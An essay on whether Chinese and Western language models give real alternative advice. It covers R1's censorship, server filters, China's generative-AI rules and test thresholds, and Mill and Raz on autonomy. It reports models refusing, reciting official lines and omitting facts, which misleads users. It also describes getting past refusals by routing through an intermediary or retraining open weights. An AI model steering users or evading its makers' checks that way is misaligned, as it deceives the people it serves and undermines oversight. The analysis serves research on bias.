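# Do Chinese and Western Language Models Offer Real Alternatives? Moral and Political Divergence as Pluralism

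## Why it matters where an AI adviser was made

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People use these models to draft letters and write code, and increasingly to ask what is true, what is right and what a government ought to do. When people ask a model such questions, they are using it as an adviser. The most capable advisers come from companies in the United States and China.

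On some questions it matters a great deal which of the two countries an adviser comes from. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. R1 replied that it could not answer. When asked about the history behind Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times and gave no account of the movement. The researchers then collected about 10,000 questions that R1 handled in one of these two ways, leaving out any that even one of three American models had treated as unsafe.

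The World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, asks people to rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and Chinese respondents give it lower ratings than Americans do. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) put this item and 18 others, on subjects such as euthanasia and the death penalty, to ten Chinese and ten American models. Across all 19 items, both groups of models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. A deliberator (a person, group or institution trying to reach a considered view) who consults models from both countries will therefore get different accounts of Taiwan but more or less the same account of divorce.

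The four most important Chinese makers in late 2026 are DeepSeek; the internet company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen series; Moonshot AI, whose current model is Kimi K3; and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, whose current model is GLM-5.3. In the United States, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, xAI makes Grok, and OpenAI makes the GPT models, of which GPT-6 Astra is the flagship. Meta published the Llama series for anyone to download and has since released a proprietary model, Muse Spark. Mistral AI, in France, is the best-known European maker.

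"Western" in this research mostly means American, and the French company Mistral's models seldom appear. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four Chinese models with five others, all from OpenAI or Meta. The ten non-Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested are also American. Because such studies compare only two countries, they don't show whether a French or Canadian adviser would resemble the American models or the Chinese ones.

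### How a model comes to have views

A company first trains a model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to reduce the average penalty, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If nine out of ten passages about an event call it a riot and the other calls it a massacre, the model that best predicts those passages will favor "riot", regardless of what happened.

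This gives a government some influence over models it has never regulated. Pan and Xu point out that decades of deletion have left little on the Chinese-language internet about certain subjects, such as protests, so models can learn little about them there. What a state publishes also matters. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports on research in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in training data and found that American models could reproduce its stock phrases.

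A newly pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so the company trains it further. In this stage, called post-training, the company shows the model sample questions with good answers, then has people compare rival answers and rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the pretraining text already had its own norms and omissions. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore objects to the common picture of post-training as a removable layer of politeness or censorship over a neutral core. If Lin is right, there is no neutral original to recover, and the useful questions are who shaped an adviser's answers and to what end. Steering here means shaping those answers toward someone's ends for reasons other than the truth of the answers or the strength of the arguments.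 Teaching a model to praise a ruling party counts as steering, unlike teaching it to do arithmetic correctly. Much of post-training lies somewhere between these cases, since a company that trains a model to be "harmless" has to decide what counts as harm.

Whoever offers the finished model to the public usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message that the user may never see. It can set a tone, list forbidden subjects or tell the model which country it comes from, all without changing the model's weights. Answers also vary by chance, because the software draws each one from a range of probable answers, so a screenshot of a single reply is weak evidence of what a model generally answers. Pan and Xu therefore put each question to each model 100 times.

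The last layer lies outside the model. Many hosted services run filters, separate programs that check the user's text before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user. These filters can be crude. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a model had to identify one Wikipedia paragraph out of as many as 1,024 by asking yes-or-no questions. Moonshot's service for Kimi K3 and Z.ai's for GLM-5.3 rejected the longest prompts without indicating which passage had caused the rejection. The experimenters removed paragraphs in batches, and after 105 requests they had traced Moonshot's rejections to three: one on a class of Taiwanese frigates, one on Luo Longji, an intellectual whom the Communist Party purged in the 1950s, and one on Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist. Cheng's paragraph also triggered Z.ai's filter. It mentions an accusation of soliciting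 prostitutes, which he denies, so a filter for sexual content may explain that case, but nothing similar explains the other two.

American services also filter. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test built on questions hidden in stories, reports that a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts to put its material to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 items that got through. The services for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 filtered none of the same material. Chinese and American filters evidently screen for different things, and a blocked prompt on either side does not show how the model itself would have answered.

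Governments, companies and users can reach these layers to very different degrees.

| Layer | A government | A company | A user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | censors or publishes what ends up online; sets rules on lawful data | chooses what to collect and what to leave out | has no practical access |
| Post-training | can make release depend on how the model answers | writes the examples and sets the rewards | can retrain a model whose weights are public |
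| System prompt | can regulate whoever runs the service | writes it for its own service | can write one when using the model through a programming interface or on a private machine |
| Filters | can require them | installs them on its own service | can avoid them by running the weights elsewhere |

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

The entries in the user's column depend heavily on whether the maker has published the model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter an open-weight model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have released open-weight models, whereas GPT, Claude and Gemini run on their makers' servers or those of licensed partners.

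A downloaded copy of a model lacks the company's filters and system prompt but keeps everything that training put into the weights. In DeepSeek's own app, Lin notes, filters on the server monitor conversations with R1 and can interrupt or overwrite an answer on a sensitive subject. Running R1 at home avoids those filters, but Naseh and colleagues found that the home copy still refused to answer or recited the official line. R1 normally writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, but these replies had none, which suggests that it was trained to give them automatically. Other groups have since retrained the public weights so that the model answers, and Lin concludes that the censorship is a substantial but partly editable part of what R1 learned.

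Even when users don't download a model, the route they use to reach it can affect whether it answers. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested twenty models on questions about company annual reports. Moonshot's own interface refused 20 of these questions for Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". When the same requests went through an outside intermediary to the same Moonshot servers, all 20 were answered. Eight of them concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another six concerned Nintendo and were apparently refused by mistake. A claim about what Kimi refuses is therefore incomplete unless it names the route, and answers obtained through an intermediary do not show that the maker's own service would give them.

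Steering is easier to locate in the Chinese models partly because their makers have published more of them. Outsiders can examine R1 to work out whether it avoids a topic because of its weights or because of the app. They cannot do this with a closed model, as Lin observes, and most of the leading American advisers are closed. This complicates any attempt to hold both sides to the same standard.

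### Three differences that people run together

Two advisers differ in moral outlook when they weigh the same facts differently. For example, one may put loyalty to family above fairness to strangers, while the other does the reverse. The divorce question is meant to test for this kind of difference.

Models can also differ in what they are allowed to say, which is separate from the moral positions they take. Among the wholly inaccurate answers that Pan and Xu examined, one from a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another answer, on internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and described the government as managing the internet in accordance with the law. Some of these failures may be ordinary errors, since the American models also gave wholly inaccurate answers 6 to 10 per cent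 of the time. But whatever their cause, they express no moral position. The invented biography, for example, does not show whether the model would defend imprisoning dissidents.

A model may also favour its home country. It can answer every question, get its facts right and still write more warmly about one government than another. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested for this by asking models for letters, reports and novel plots about American and Chinese affairs, and found it on both sides.

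One reply can combine several of these. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, quotes Kimi K2.5's reply to a question about how Australia views the international order. After a sentence on Australia, the reply turns to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. It leaves the question largely unanswered and compliments China, but this does not show that Kimi has Confucian or collectivist values.

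The distinction matters because each kind of difference calls for a different remedy. If a rule has removed a fact from a model's answers, a reader can find it in any source the rule doesn't cover, and an encyclopaedia works as well as a second model. If a model favours a government, a reader can compare its answers with other sources, though the truth need not lie midway between two partisan accounts. Only a difference in moral outlook would give someone weighing a decision another view of what is worth wanting, and this difference is the hardest of the three to infer from headlines about censorship.

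### The long reflection

How much this matters depends on how much of its thinking a society does with such advisers. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have described an extreme case. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord imagines that humanity has made itself safe from destruction and can take its time to decide which future it wants. He calls this period the long reflection. People would use it to work out what is of value before anyone makes an irreversible choice, such as how to settle other star systems. *Long reflection*, a reference entry from the effective altruism community, gives estimates of its length ranging from centuries to millions of years.

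*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill gives his reasons. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill argues that people today are probably making equally deep mistakes, so they should keep their options open while they look for those mistakes. He thinks it would be reckless to tell capable AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while humans judge what is right, at least at first.

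Steered advisers would threaten this division of labour. People would still reach their own verdicts, but from arguments that somebody else had selected. An adviser might never raise a particular argument, or might always present it in its weakest form, and the conclusions one generation reached this way would be the next generation's starting point. MacAskill also hopes that if some moral view is correct, well-informed people with ample time would converge on it, and he would take a failure to converge as a reason to doubt that there is a fact of the matter. Advisers that all leaned the same way would spoil this test, because the people who consulted them could converge because of that lean and be unable to tell.

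*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* questions whether humanity could ever reach such a period. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, argues that a future controlled by careful and modest thinkers is the one that least needs help, and that the worse danger is that events will pass a point of no return before such people have any control. This objection is a reason not to rely on a distant age of wisdom, but if anything it makes the quality of present advisers more important. A country drafting a constitution, or one person deciding whether to leave a religion, needs the same access to unwelcome arguments.

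A familiar remedy for a biased adviser is to consult a second one with a different bias. DeepSeek has no evident motive to hide the failings of American governments, and no law obliges OpenAI to repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan, so each may supply what the other leaves out. Rival states might therefore provide a useful check on bias without intending to.

It is uncertain whether Chinese and Western models offer real alternatives. Rivalry gives each side a reason to contradict the other where their interests conflict, as they do over Taiwan, but not on questions such as divorce or what people owe to animals. On those questions, models trained on much the same text could make the same error, and comparing their answers would not reveal it. Even where the models disagree, they may give someone weighing a question little to reason with if each defends its own government. A real alternative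 would have to differ on the question at hand, for reasons that person can examine, and not share most of the other model's errors.

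## What would make a second adviser a real alternative

That definition sets three conditions. In practice, a deliberator also needs to be able to notice what an adviser leaves out and to have access to both advisers. A pair of advisers can meet all five conditions on one question and fail them on the next, so it makes little sense to ask whether Chinese and Western models are real alternatives in general.

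### Five conditions

Two advisers are real alternatives only if they differ on the question the deliberator is asking. Chinese and American models differ on Taiwan but mostly not on divorce. Their disagreement about Taiwan doesn't help someone deciding whether to end a marriage.

A second adviser is a real alternative only if it supports its different view with reasons that the deliberator can examine. Disagreement alone is not enough, since an adviser that tossed a coin would often contradict a sensible one. Suppose a hospital ethics committee asks whether people should be free to sell a kidney. One adviser argues that a ban causes deaths among patients waiting for a transplant, and the other argues that poor sellers would carry the risks for rich buyers. The committee can look up deaths on the waiting list, find out what happens to donors' health, and discuss how much a seller's poverty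 matters. R1's stock reply on Taiwan fails this condition because it offers a conclusion and no history to check. The arguments a model writes out may not be what produced its answer, but the committee can still judge them on their merits.

Errors are largely independent when they come from different sources. One office might estimate a city's population from tax records and another from school enrolment, and a mistake in the tax records would not affect the second estimate. If two models learned the same false date from the same encyclopaedia article, their errors are not independent, even if companies on different continents trained them. A reader who gets that date from both models learns almost nothing more than from one.

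When R1 replies that it cannot discuss Tiananmen Square, the reader knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. But the answer on internet censorship that left out the Great Firewall seems complete, so a careful reader is less likely to notice the gap, and an open refusal does that reader less harm. A second adviser that mentions the firewall exposes the omission, while one that also leaves it out makes the first answer seem more complete.

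Finally, the deliberator has to be able to reach both advisers. A student who can open both apps and read the answers meets this condition. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill described a case that fails it. He wrote that the Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them, while lay people needed special permission that was hard to get. A government that let only its own researchers use foreign models would recreate this arrangement, since the society would contain a real alternative that most of its members could not use.

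### A bias that comparison cannot reveal

Independence of errors is the hardest of these conditions to check, because a deliberator sees answers and not errors. A simple model makes the difficulty exact. Suppose that a question has a numerical answer t, such as how many percentage points a planned tax would add to unemployment. Adviser i reports

sᵢ = t + c + bᵢ + eᵢ

Here c is the shared bias, an error that all the advisers make in the same direction. The term bᵢ is the adviser's own bias, and eᵢ is noise, the chance variation between one reply and the next. Putting the question to the same adviser many times and averaging the replies shrinks the noise but leaves both biases as they were. Once the noise is negligible, the difference between two advisers is

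s₁ − s₂ = b₁ − b₂

Both t and c have dropped out, so comparing the advisers shows the difference between their individual biases but not the error they share.

Suppose the tax has no effect on unemployment, so the true answer is 0. The advisers share a bias of +2 and have individual biases of +1 and −1, so they report 3 and 1. Both reports overstate the effect, so a reader who makes the natural assumption that the answer lies between them, perhaps at 2, will be wrong. Without the shared bias, the reports would be +1 and −1, the truth would lie between them, and their midpoint would be exactly right. The reports are two points apart in both cases, so the reader cannot tell from the gap whether the advisers share a bias. With these individual biases, the truth lies within the range only if the shared bias is no larger than 1 in either direction.

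Consulting more advisers of the same kind does not remove the bias they share. If their individual biases cancel out across a large group, the group's average settles at t + c, which is 2, and the deliberator grows more confident in a wrong number. An unbiased adviser would report 0, but alongside reports of 3 and 1 this would look like one more opinion, and the median of the three would still be wrong, at 1. To detect the shared bias, the deliberator needs something from outside the group, such as a measurement, an archive, or a test question whose answer she already knows.

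### When one adviser refuses

If the first adviser declines to answer, the deliberator has only the second adviser's report, s₂, with whatever biases it contains, and nothing to compare it with.

The second adviser fills the gap if it answers, if its information comes from sources that the first adviser's censors did not reach, and if the deliberator can check at least part of what it reports. An American model's account of the killings around Tiananmen Square can meet all three conditions, because it can name witnesses and documents that the deliberator can find. The same model may have no information about a small protest whose traces censors deleted from the Chinese-language internet, and may invent an answer if asked. If the second adviser answers freely but with a slant of its own, the deliberator gets a biased report in place of a missing one and has nothing to compare it with.

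Selective refusals can mislead even when every answer is accurate. Suppose a government carried out ten policies, of which five succeeded and five failed. If each success counts as +1 and each failure as −1, the average is 0. An adviser describes each policy correctly but refuses to discuss four of the failures. The remaining six policies average about 0.67, so a mediocre government looks like a good one. A second adviser corrects this by discussing the four missing failures. If it refuses to discuss the same four, whatever its reasons, the two advisers agree and the reader still sees the inflated average, even though both are accurate.

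### How much a second adviser is worth

Statisticians have a way to express how much overlapping errors reduce the value of extra advisers. Take n equally reliable advisers whose errors each have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. A correlation of 0 means that one adviser's error gives no indication of the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that the errors rise and fall together. The variance of the advisers' average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, whereas m fully independent advisers would have an average with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent advisers:

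m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Two advisers with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 2/1.8, or about 1.1 independent ones.

| Advisers consulted | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

When advisers' errors are positively correlated, adding advisers cannot raise the total above 1/r, which is 1.25 when r is 0.8. A correlation that high can arise in ordinary circumstances. Suppose the shared error varies from question to question around zero with a standard deviation of 2, while each adviser's separate errors have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the overall variance, 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

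The same kind of calculation applies to omissions. Suppose each adviser overlooks some important argument 30 per cent of the time. Both will miss it 9 per cent of the time if their omissions are independent, but about 26 per cent of the time if their omissions have a correlation of 0.8, in which case the second adviser hardly helps.

Advisers' errors can also be negatively correlated, which is the mathematical reason to consult rivals. Two advisers whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are worth four independent ones, because when one's estimate is too high, the other's tends to be too low.

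The formula assumes that the advisers are equally reliable, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the deliberator averages numerical answers with equal weights. It also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. A constant shared bias violates this assumption, and averaging does not reduce it, however large m is. A correlation measured on questions with known answers also may not hold elsewhere, since two models might make unrelated errors about chemistry but the same errors about religion.

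Moral questions are a deeper problem, because calculating a correlation between errors requires knowing the right answers, and people often do not agree on those. Agreement between advisers is a poor substitute for that correlation, since few people would take two advisers' condemnation of slavery as a sign that they share a bias. If there is no moral fact, then t has no value, and it is unclear what c would measure. Averaging also makes little sense, because the midpoint between "always wrong" and "never wrong" is a position that neither adviser has defended. The formula still applies to the factual parts of a moral dispute, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. For the rest, a second adviser can contribute arguments instead.

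### Whether the disagreement has to be sincere

Mill thought people need to hear arguments against their own opinions even when those opinions are true. "He who knows only his own side of the case," he wrote, "knows little of that." He made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. In morals and politics, he thought three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering whatever seems to favour its rivals. He also thought people should hear the rival arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers with refutations attached.

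Mill's requirement that advocates believe what they argue would, taken strictly, disqualify every language model, since it is uncertain whether any of them believes anything. It would certainly disqualify a steered one. But Mill adds later in the passage that where an important truth has no opponents, people must imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise. A devil's advocate need not believe the case. Sincerity seems to matter to Mill mainly because believers usually know the best arguments for their position and press them hardest. If so, an insincere adviser that argued equally well would be just as useful.

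Steered advisers often repeat a position without arguing for it. Repetition can be enough for a state that wants obedience, and R1's stock lines on Taiwan are close to what Mill thought remains of a creed that nobody disputes, "a few phrases retained by rote". An American model asked to argue Beijing's case might well make it more persuasively. But the reader would then be hearing one side's case as the other side's adviser presents it, which was Mill's worry about teachers. A Chinese adviser that can argue freely is useful even if the American one has already made the case, because she can use it to check whether the American version left out the best points.

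Mill's chapter also makes an argument more favourable to partisans, which is that two conflicting doctrines most often each hold part of the truth. His example is Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when educated Europeans were infatuated with it. Mill judged the prevailing opinion nearer the truth than Rousseau's, but thought Rousseau supplied what it lacked, including the value of a simple life. Models steered in opposite directions could be useful in the same way if each side's exaggerations contained something true that the other had left out.

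A second adviser could not correct a premise that it shares with the first. Mill saw this problem in the disputations of medieval schools, where pupils had to understand both their own opinion and the opposing one. He admired the training but considered it an "incurable defect" that the premises came from authority. Pupils could contest every inference without ever questioning those premises. In the model above, they had different values of b but the same c.

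Mill also argued that social stigma in the England of his day suppressed opinions more effectively than the threat of prison did in many other countries. Similarly, a company that trains its model to avoid upsetting customers may remove an argument that no law forbids, and the deliberator then doesn't hear it, just as if a government censor had removed it.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz held that an autonomous person is part author of her life. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz's example of someone without adequate options is a man who has fallen into a pit. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, points out that the man still has some choices, but only trivial ones. If two advisers differ only in which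 government they praise, the choice between them is similarly trivial for someone wondering how to live.

Raz's options are ways to live rather than sources of advice, but advice affects which ways of life a person can see. If both of a young woman's advisers assume that she will marry, her range of options is narrower than she knows. Wall discusses someone who deliberates among several options, unaware that only one is available, and happens to choose that one. He argues that on learning the truth, this person would think the choice had lacked something important. People who consult two advisers with the same bias are in a similar position when they choose between opinions.

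More options are not always better, as Wall also argues, because some entice people away from plans they would endorse on reflection. Raz's requirement of independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation, is stricter still. In a passage that Penner quotes in *Taking Raz Seriously*, Raz says that independence "cannot be reduced to any of the others". A second manipulator therefore adds to a person's options without making her independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes one manipulative tactic as exaggerating the advantages of one choice and understating those of another. An adviser that favours a government does much the same.

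None of this requires advisers to be sincere. A barrister argues for whichever client has hired her, and this does not deceive the jury, because everyone in court knows it is her job. On Raz's account, then, opposed steering looks acceptable where it is open enough for the deliberator to take it into account, but having two opposed advisers does not excuse steering that neither discloses.

Raz also held that bad options add nothing to the value of autonomy, which might suggest that a propagandist is worthless as an adviser. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* judges Raz's claim too strong, and Wall argues that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range. That seems right for advice, because someone who hears an official line and rejects it has made her own decision, which she could not have made if a well-meaning censor had kept the line from her.

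### What the mathematics of diversity supports

People who argue that diverse groups think better often cite *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, which Hong and Page published in 2004. Its computer experiment gave each of 2,000 points on a circle a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a rule such as (1, 4, 11), which checks the point one step ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three checks finds one. With steps of up to 20, there are 6,840 such rules. Group members take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped. Over 50 trials, the ten individually best rules averaged 93.5 as a group, while ten rules drawn at random averaged 96.1. The best rules resembled one another and so tended to stop at the same points.

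Hong and Page also proved a theorem with the same conclusion, but Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. She illustrates this with six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a group that includes all six, who by assumption can always solve the problem together. Choosing the best fifty from 10,000 throws almost certainly produces fifty copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails, so the first group wins. Thompson also reran the experiment on the circle with the most diverse groups possible by Hong and Page's own measure. Every one of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she credits the original result to randomness rather than diversity.

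*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* defends the theorem and calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, though it finds considerable value in her discussion of randomness. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these problem-solving models are not reliable evidence of whether or when it does. The theorem does not prove that adding a Chinese model to an American one improves judgement, and Thompson's rerun is a reason not to choose a second adviser simply because it disagrees with the first as much as possible.

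A group of searchers can get stuck only at a point where every member is stuck, so it matters whether the members' blind spots overlap. The paper makes this observation, and it holds without the theorem. Thompson usefully points out that ten copies of an algorithm set to paint a house will all paint the same wall. Similarly, five apps built on one open-weight model are one adviser for most purposes.

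Hong and Page's solvers have no beliefs, so they can't be sincere or insincere, but they all pursue the same goal. Each moves only to a point that is better for the whole group. A propagandist has a different goal. Suppose the current policy is worth 60 to the public, and he recommends one worth 40 to the public and 90 to his employer. If the deliberator can judge the public value herself, she rejects the proposal, having lost a little time, and can still accept any good idea he has. If she depends on his valuation, she ends up worse off. Her own judgment protects her least on moral questions, because the dispute is often about what counts as better.

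### Two propagandists with opposite aims

Suppose that rival governments A and B each employ an adviser to make his own government look good and the other look bad. There has been an accident at a chemical plant in A. Both advisers have the inspectors' report, and neither can forge or alter it. A's adviser will publish the report if it clears the plant, and B's adviser will publish it if it blames the plant. A listener who hears both will see the report either way, even though neither adviser cares about the truth. If she heard only A's adviser, she would see the report only if it cleared the plant. Otherwise, she might guess the truth from his silence, but only if she knew he had the report.

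Besides documents, a careful listener can learn from what each adviser admits or leaves out. If A's adviser concedes that workers died, that is better evidence than an accusation from B, because the concession goes against his purpose. If B's adviser could uncover a scandal and has every reason to publicise one, but alleges none, that is some evidence that there was none.

All of this works only if the listener can check the claims. If ten people died but A's adviser reports no deaths and B's reports a thousand, the midpoint is 500, fifty times the true number. Opposite errors cancel only when they are about the same size, and nothing ensures that two propagandists will distort the truth by the same amount.

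Other things stay hidden from even the most careful listener. If both governments sell weapons to the same dictator, neither adviser will mention it. Neither has any reason to speak for people outside the quarrel, such as the citizens of a small neighbouring country. Both may also assume that national power is what matters and present every issue as a contest for it, so a listener might never hear that it might not be worth much. Mill feared the "quiet suppression of half" of the truth more than open conflict between its parts, and opposed propagandists remedy that suppression only where their employers' interests diverge.

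Whether a second adviser helps also depends on the listener. Mill conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent asserts it. He thought the benefit goes to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". A loyal citizen of A may treat what B's adviser says only as proof of B's malice.

Language models differ from these imaginary propagandists in ways that make them both less and more useful as second advisers. A model generally answers the question it is given and does not look for a rival's scandals, so the inspectors' report may never come up unless the user asks about the plant. And when two models are steered in opposite directions through refusals and stock phrases, the user gets two sets of gaps and very little debate. But a user can question a model for as long as she likes, which few human propagandists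 would tolerate. She can ask an American model for the best case for a Chinese policy, ask a Chinese model what that case leaves out, and then do the same in the other direction. This works only where training and filters allow the models to answer, which depends partly on what the law requires of their makers.

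## What governments require models to say and not to say

The Chinese government sets rules for what public chatbots may produce, and companies must test their models against them. The American order on ideological bias in AI covers only models the federal government buys. Companies in both countries also steer their models in ways that no law requires.

### The Chinese rules, from law to test score

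China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven central government agencies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. It bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or encourages separatism. It also bans "fake and harmful information" and the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. Providers must also work to prevent discrimination and make answers more accurate.

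Many countries restrict some of this content. The ban on harming the nation's image is more unusual, because a true statement can break it. For example, an accurate account of a famine may embarrass the government that caused it. Article 4 contains both this ban and a call for accuracy, but does not specify which takes priority when they conflict.

Article 17 applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which seems to include any popular chatbot. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. The Cyberspace Administration reported that 346 services had completed the filing process by the end of March 2025. In April it announced a three-month campaign against misuse of AI, which targeted, among others, services that had not completed the process.

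The duties continue once a service is running. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and what rules the company gave the people who labelled it. Article 21 applies the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set none, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

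An engineer could not tell from the law alone whether a particular model complies, so TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, turned it into a series of tests in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard with the same name and main test figures, took effect on 1 November 2025. Both texts list 31 risks. Eight come under core socialist values and closely follow the bans in Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest include breaches of copyright and privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

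Testing starts with the training data. The company takes a random sample from each source, such as a website, and must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters the data it has collected. At least 96 per cent must be free of such material when people check 4,000 or more randomly chosen items, and at least 98 per cent when software checks a tenth or more of the data.

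The company also compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week. The list needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so the company decides what most of the list will cover.

Finally, the company tests the model's answers with three sets of questions.

| What the company tests | Questions it must prepare | Questions it must sample | Result needed to pass |
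|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | the model refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 | 300 | the model refuses no more than 5% |

The company writes these questions itself and should update them every month. Under the 2024 text, it could also run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality had to sign the report, which the company submitted when it filed. Neither text mentions Tiananmen Square, Taiwan or any other specific subject, so companies have to work out what the regulator would object to. A company that allows too much risks suspension, while one that refuses unnecessarily loses little, so companies have a reason to refuse when unsure.

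The third set of questions limits refusals. It must cover China's political system, history, image, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 15 questions in a sample of 300. A company therefore cannot pass by training its model to avoid Chinese politics altogether. If someone asks how China is governed, the model normally has to answer, and the answer must not harm the national image. The simplest way to meet both requirements is to give a favourable account and leave out the rest. Neither text orders companies to do this, but together the requirements reward the omissions that readers are least likely to notice, as in the answer about internet censorship that left out the Great Firewall.

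Both texts also require companies to make answers more accurate, which the texts describe as conforming better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". A correct answer that most people reject could count as less accurate because it conflicts with "mainstream perception".

The 2025 standard is formally less strict than its figures suggest. The GB/T in its number marks it as a recommended national standard, not a compulsory one. The 90 per cent requirement is in the main text, but the required refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the English translation, questions whether regulators can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely. However, according to its introduction, the standard supports filing and evaluation, so a company that wants to file successfully has good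 reason to meet the figures.

The companies also helped write the tests. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft the 2025 standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Alibaba and Zhipu, now Z.ai, helped draft the 2024 text.

### How the Chinese rules reach people abroad

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or a programming interface. They do not cover a university that develops a model for research or a company that uses one internally. If a foreign service available in China breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it (Article 20).

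These rules do not bind a student in Nairobi who downloads R1 and runs it on her own computer, because she offers no service to the Chinese public. The Measures also do not stop her from retraining the model to answer more freely. The rules can still affect the answers she gets, because they influenced how DeepSeek trained the model.

A note in both standards defines model-generated content as what the model itself produces, before any further processing. The 90 per cent requirement applies to this raw output, so a company has to train the model to avoid bad answers and cannot raise its score by adding a filter that catches them afterwards. This fits the evidence from Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1 still refused or recited the official line when they ran it outside DeepSeek's app. Their finding does not prove that DeepSeek trained R1 that way because of the standards. The company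 could have trained one version for its Chinese service and released another, but that would have been extra work.

The 2024 text contained two other rules that mattered for models abroad. Companies could not train on information that the authorities had blocked, and anyone building a service on another company's model had to use one that its maker had filed with the regulator. The first rule affects what a model knows as well as what it will say, so retraining a model to be more candid would not restore facts it never learned. The main text of the 2025 standard contains neither rule, but models trained under the 2024 text may still lack such facts.

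The 2025 standard also requires the test questions to cover every language that a service supports, including English. The 2024 text had no such requirement. A company that follows the new standard closely would therefore test its model's English answers for harm to China's national image, even if most people who read them live outside China.

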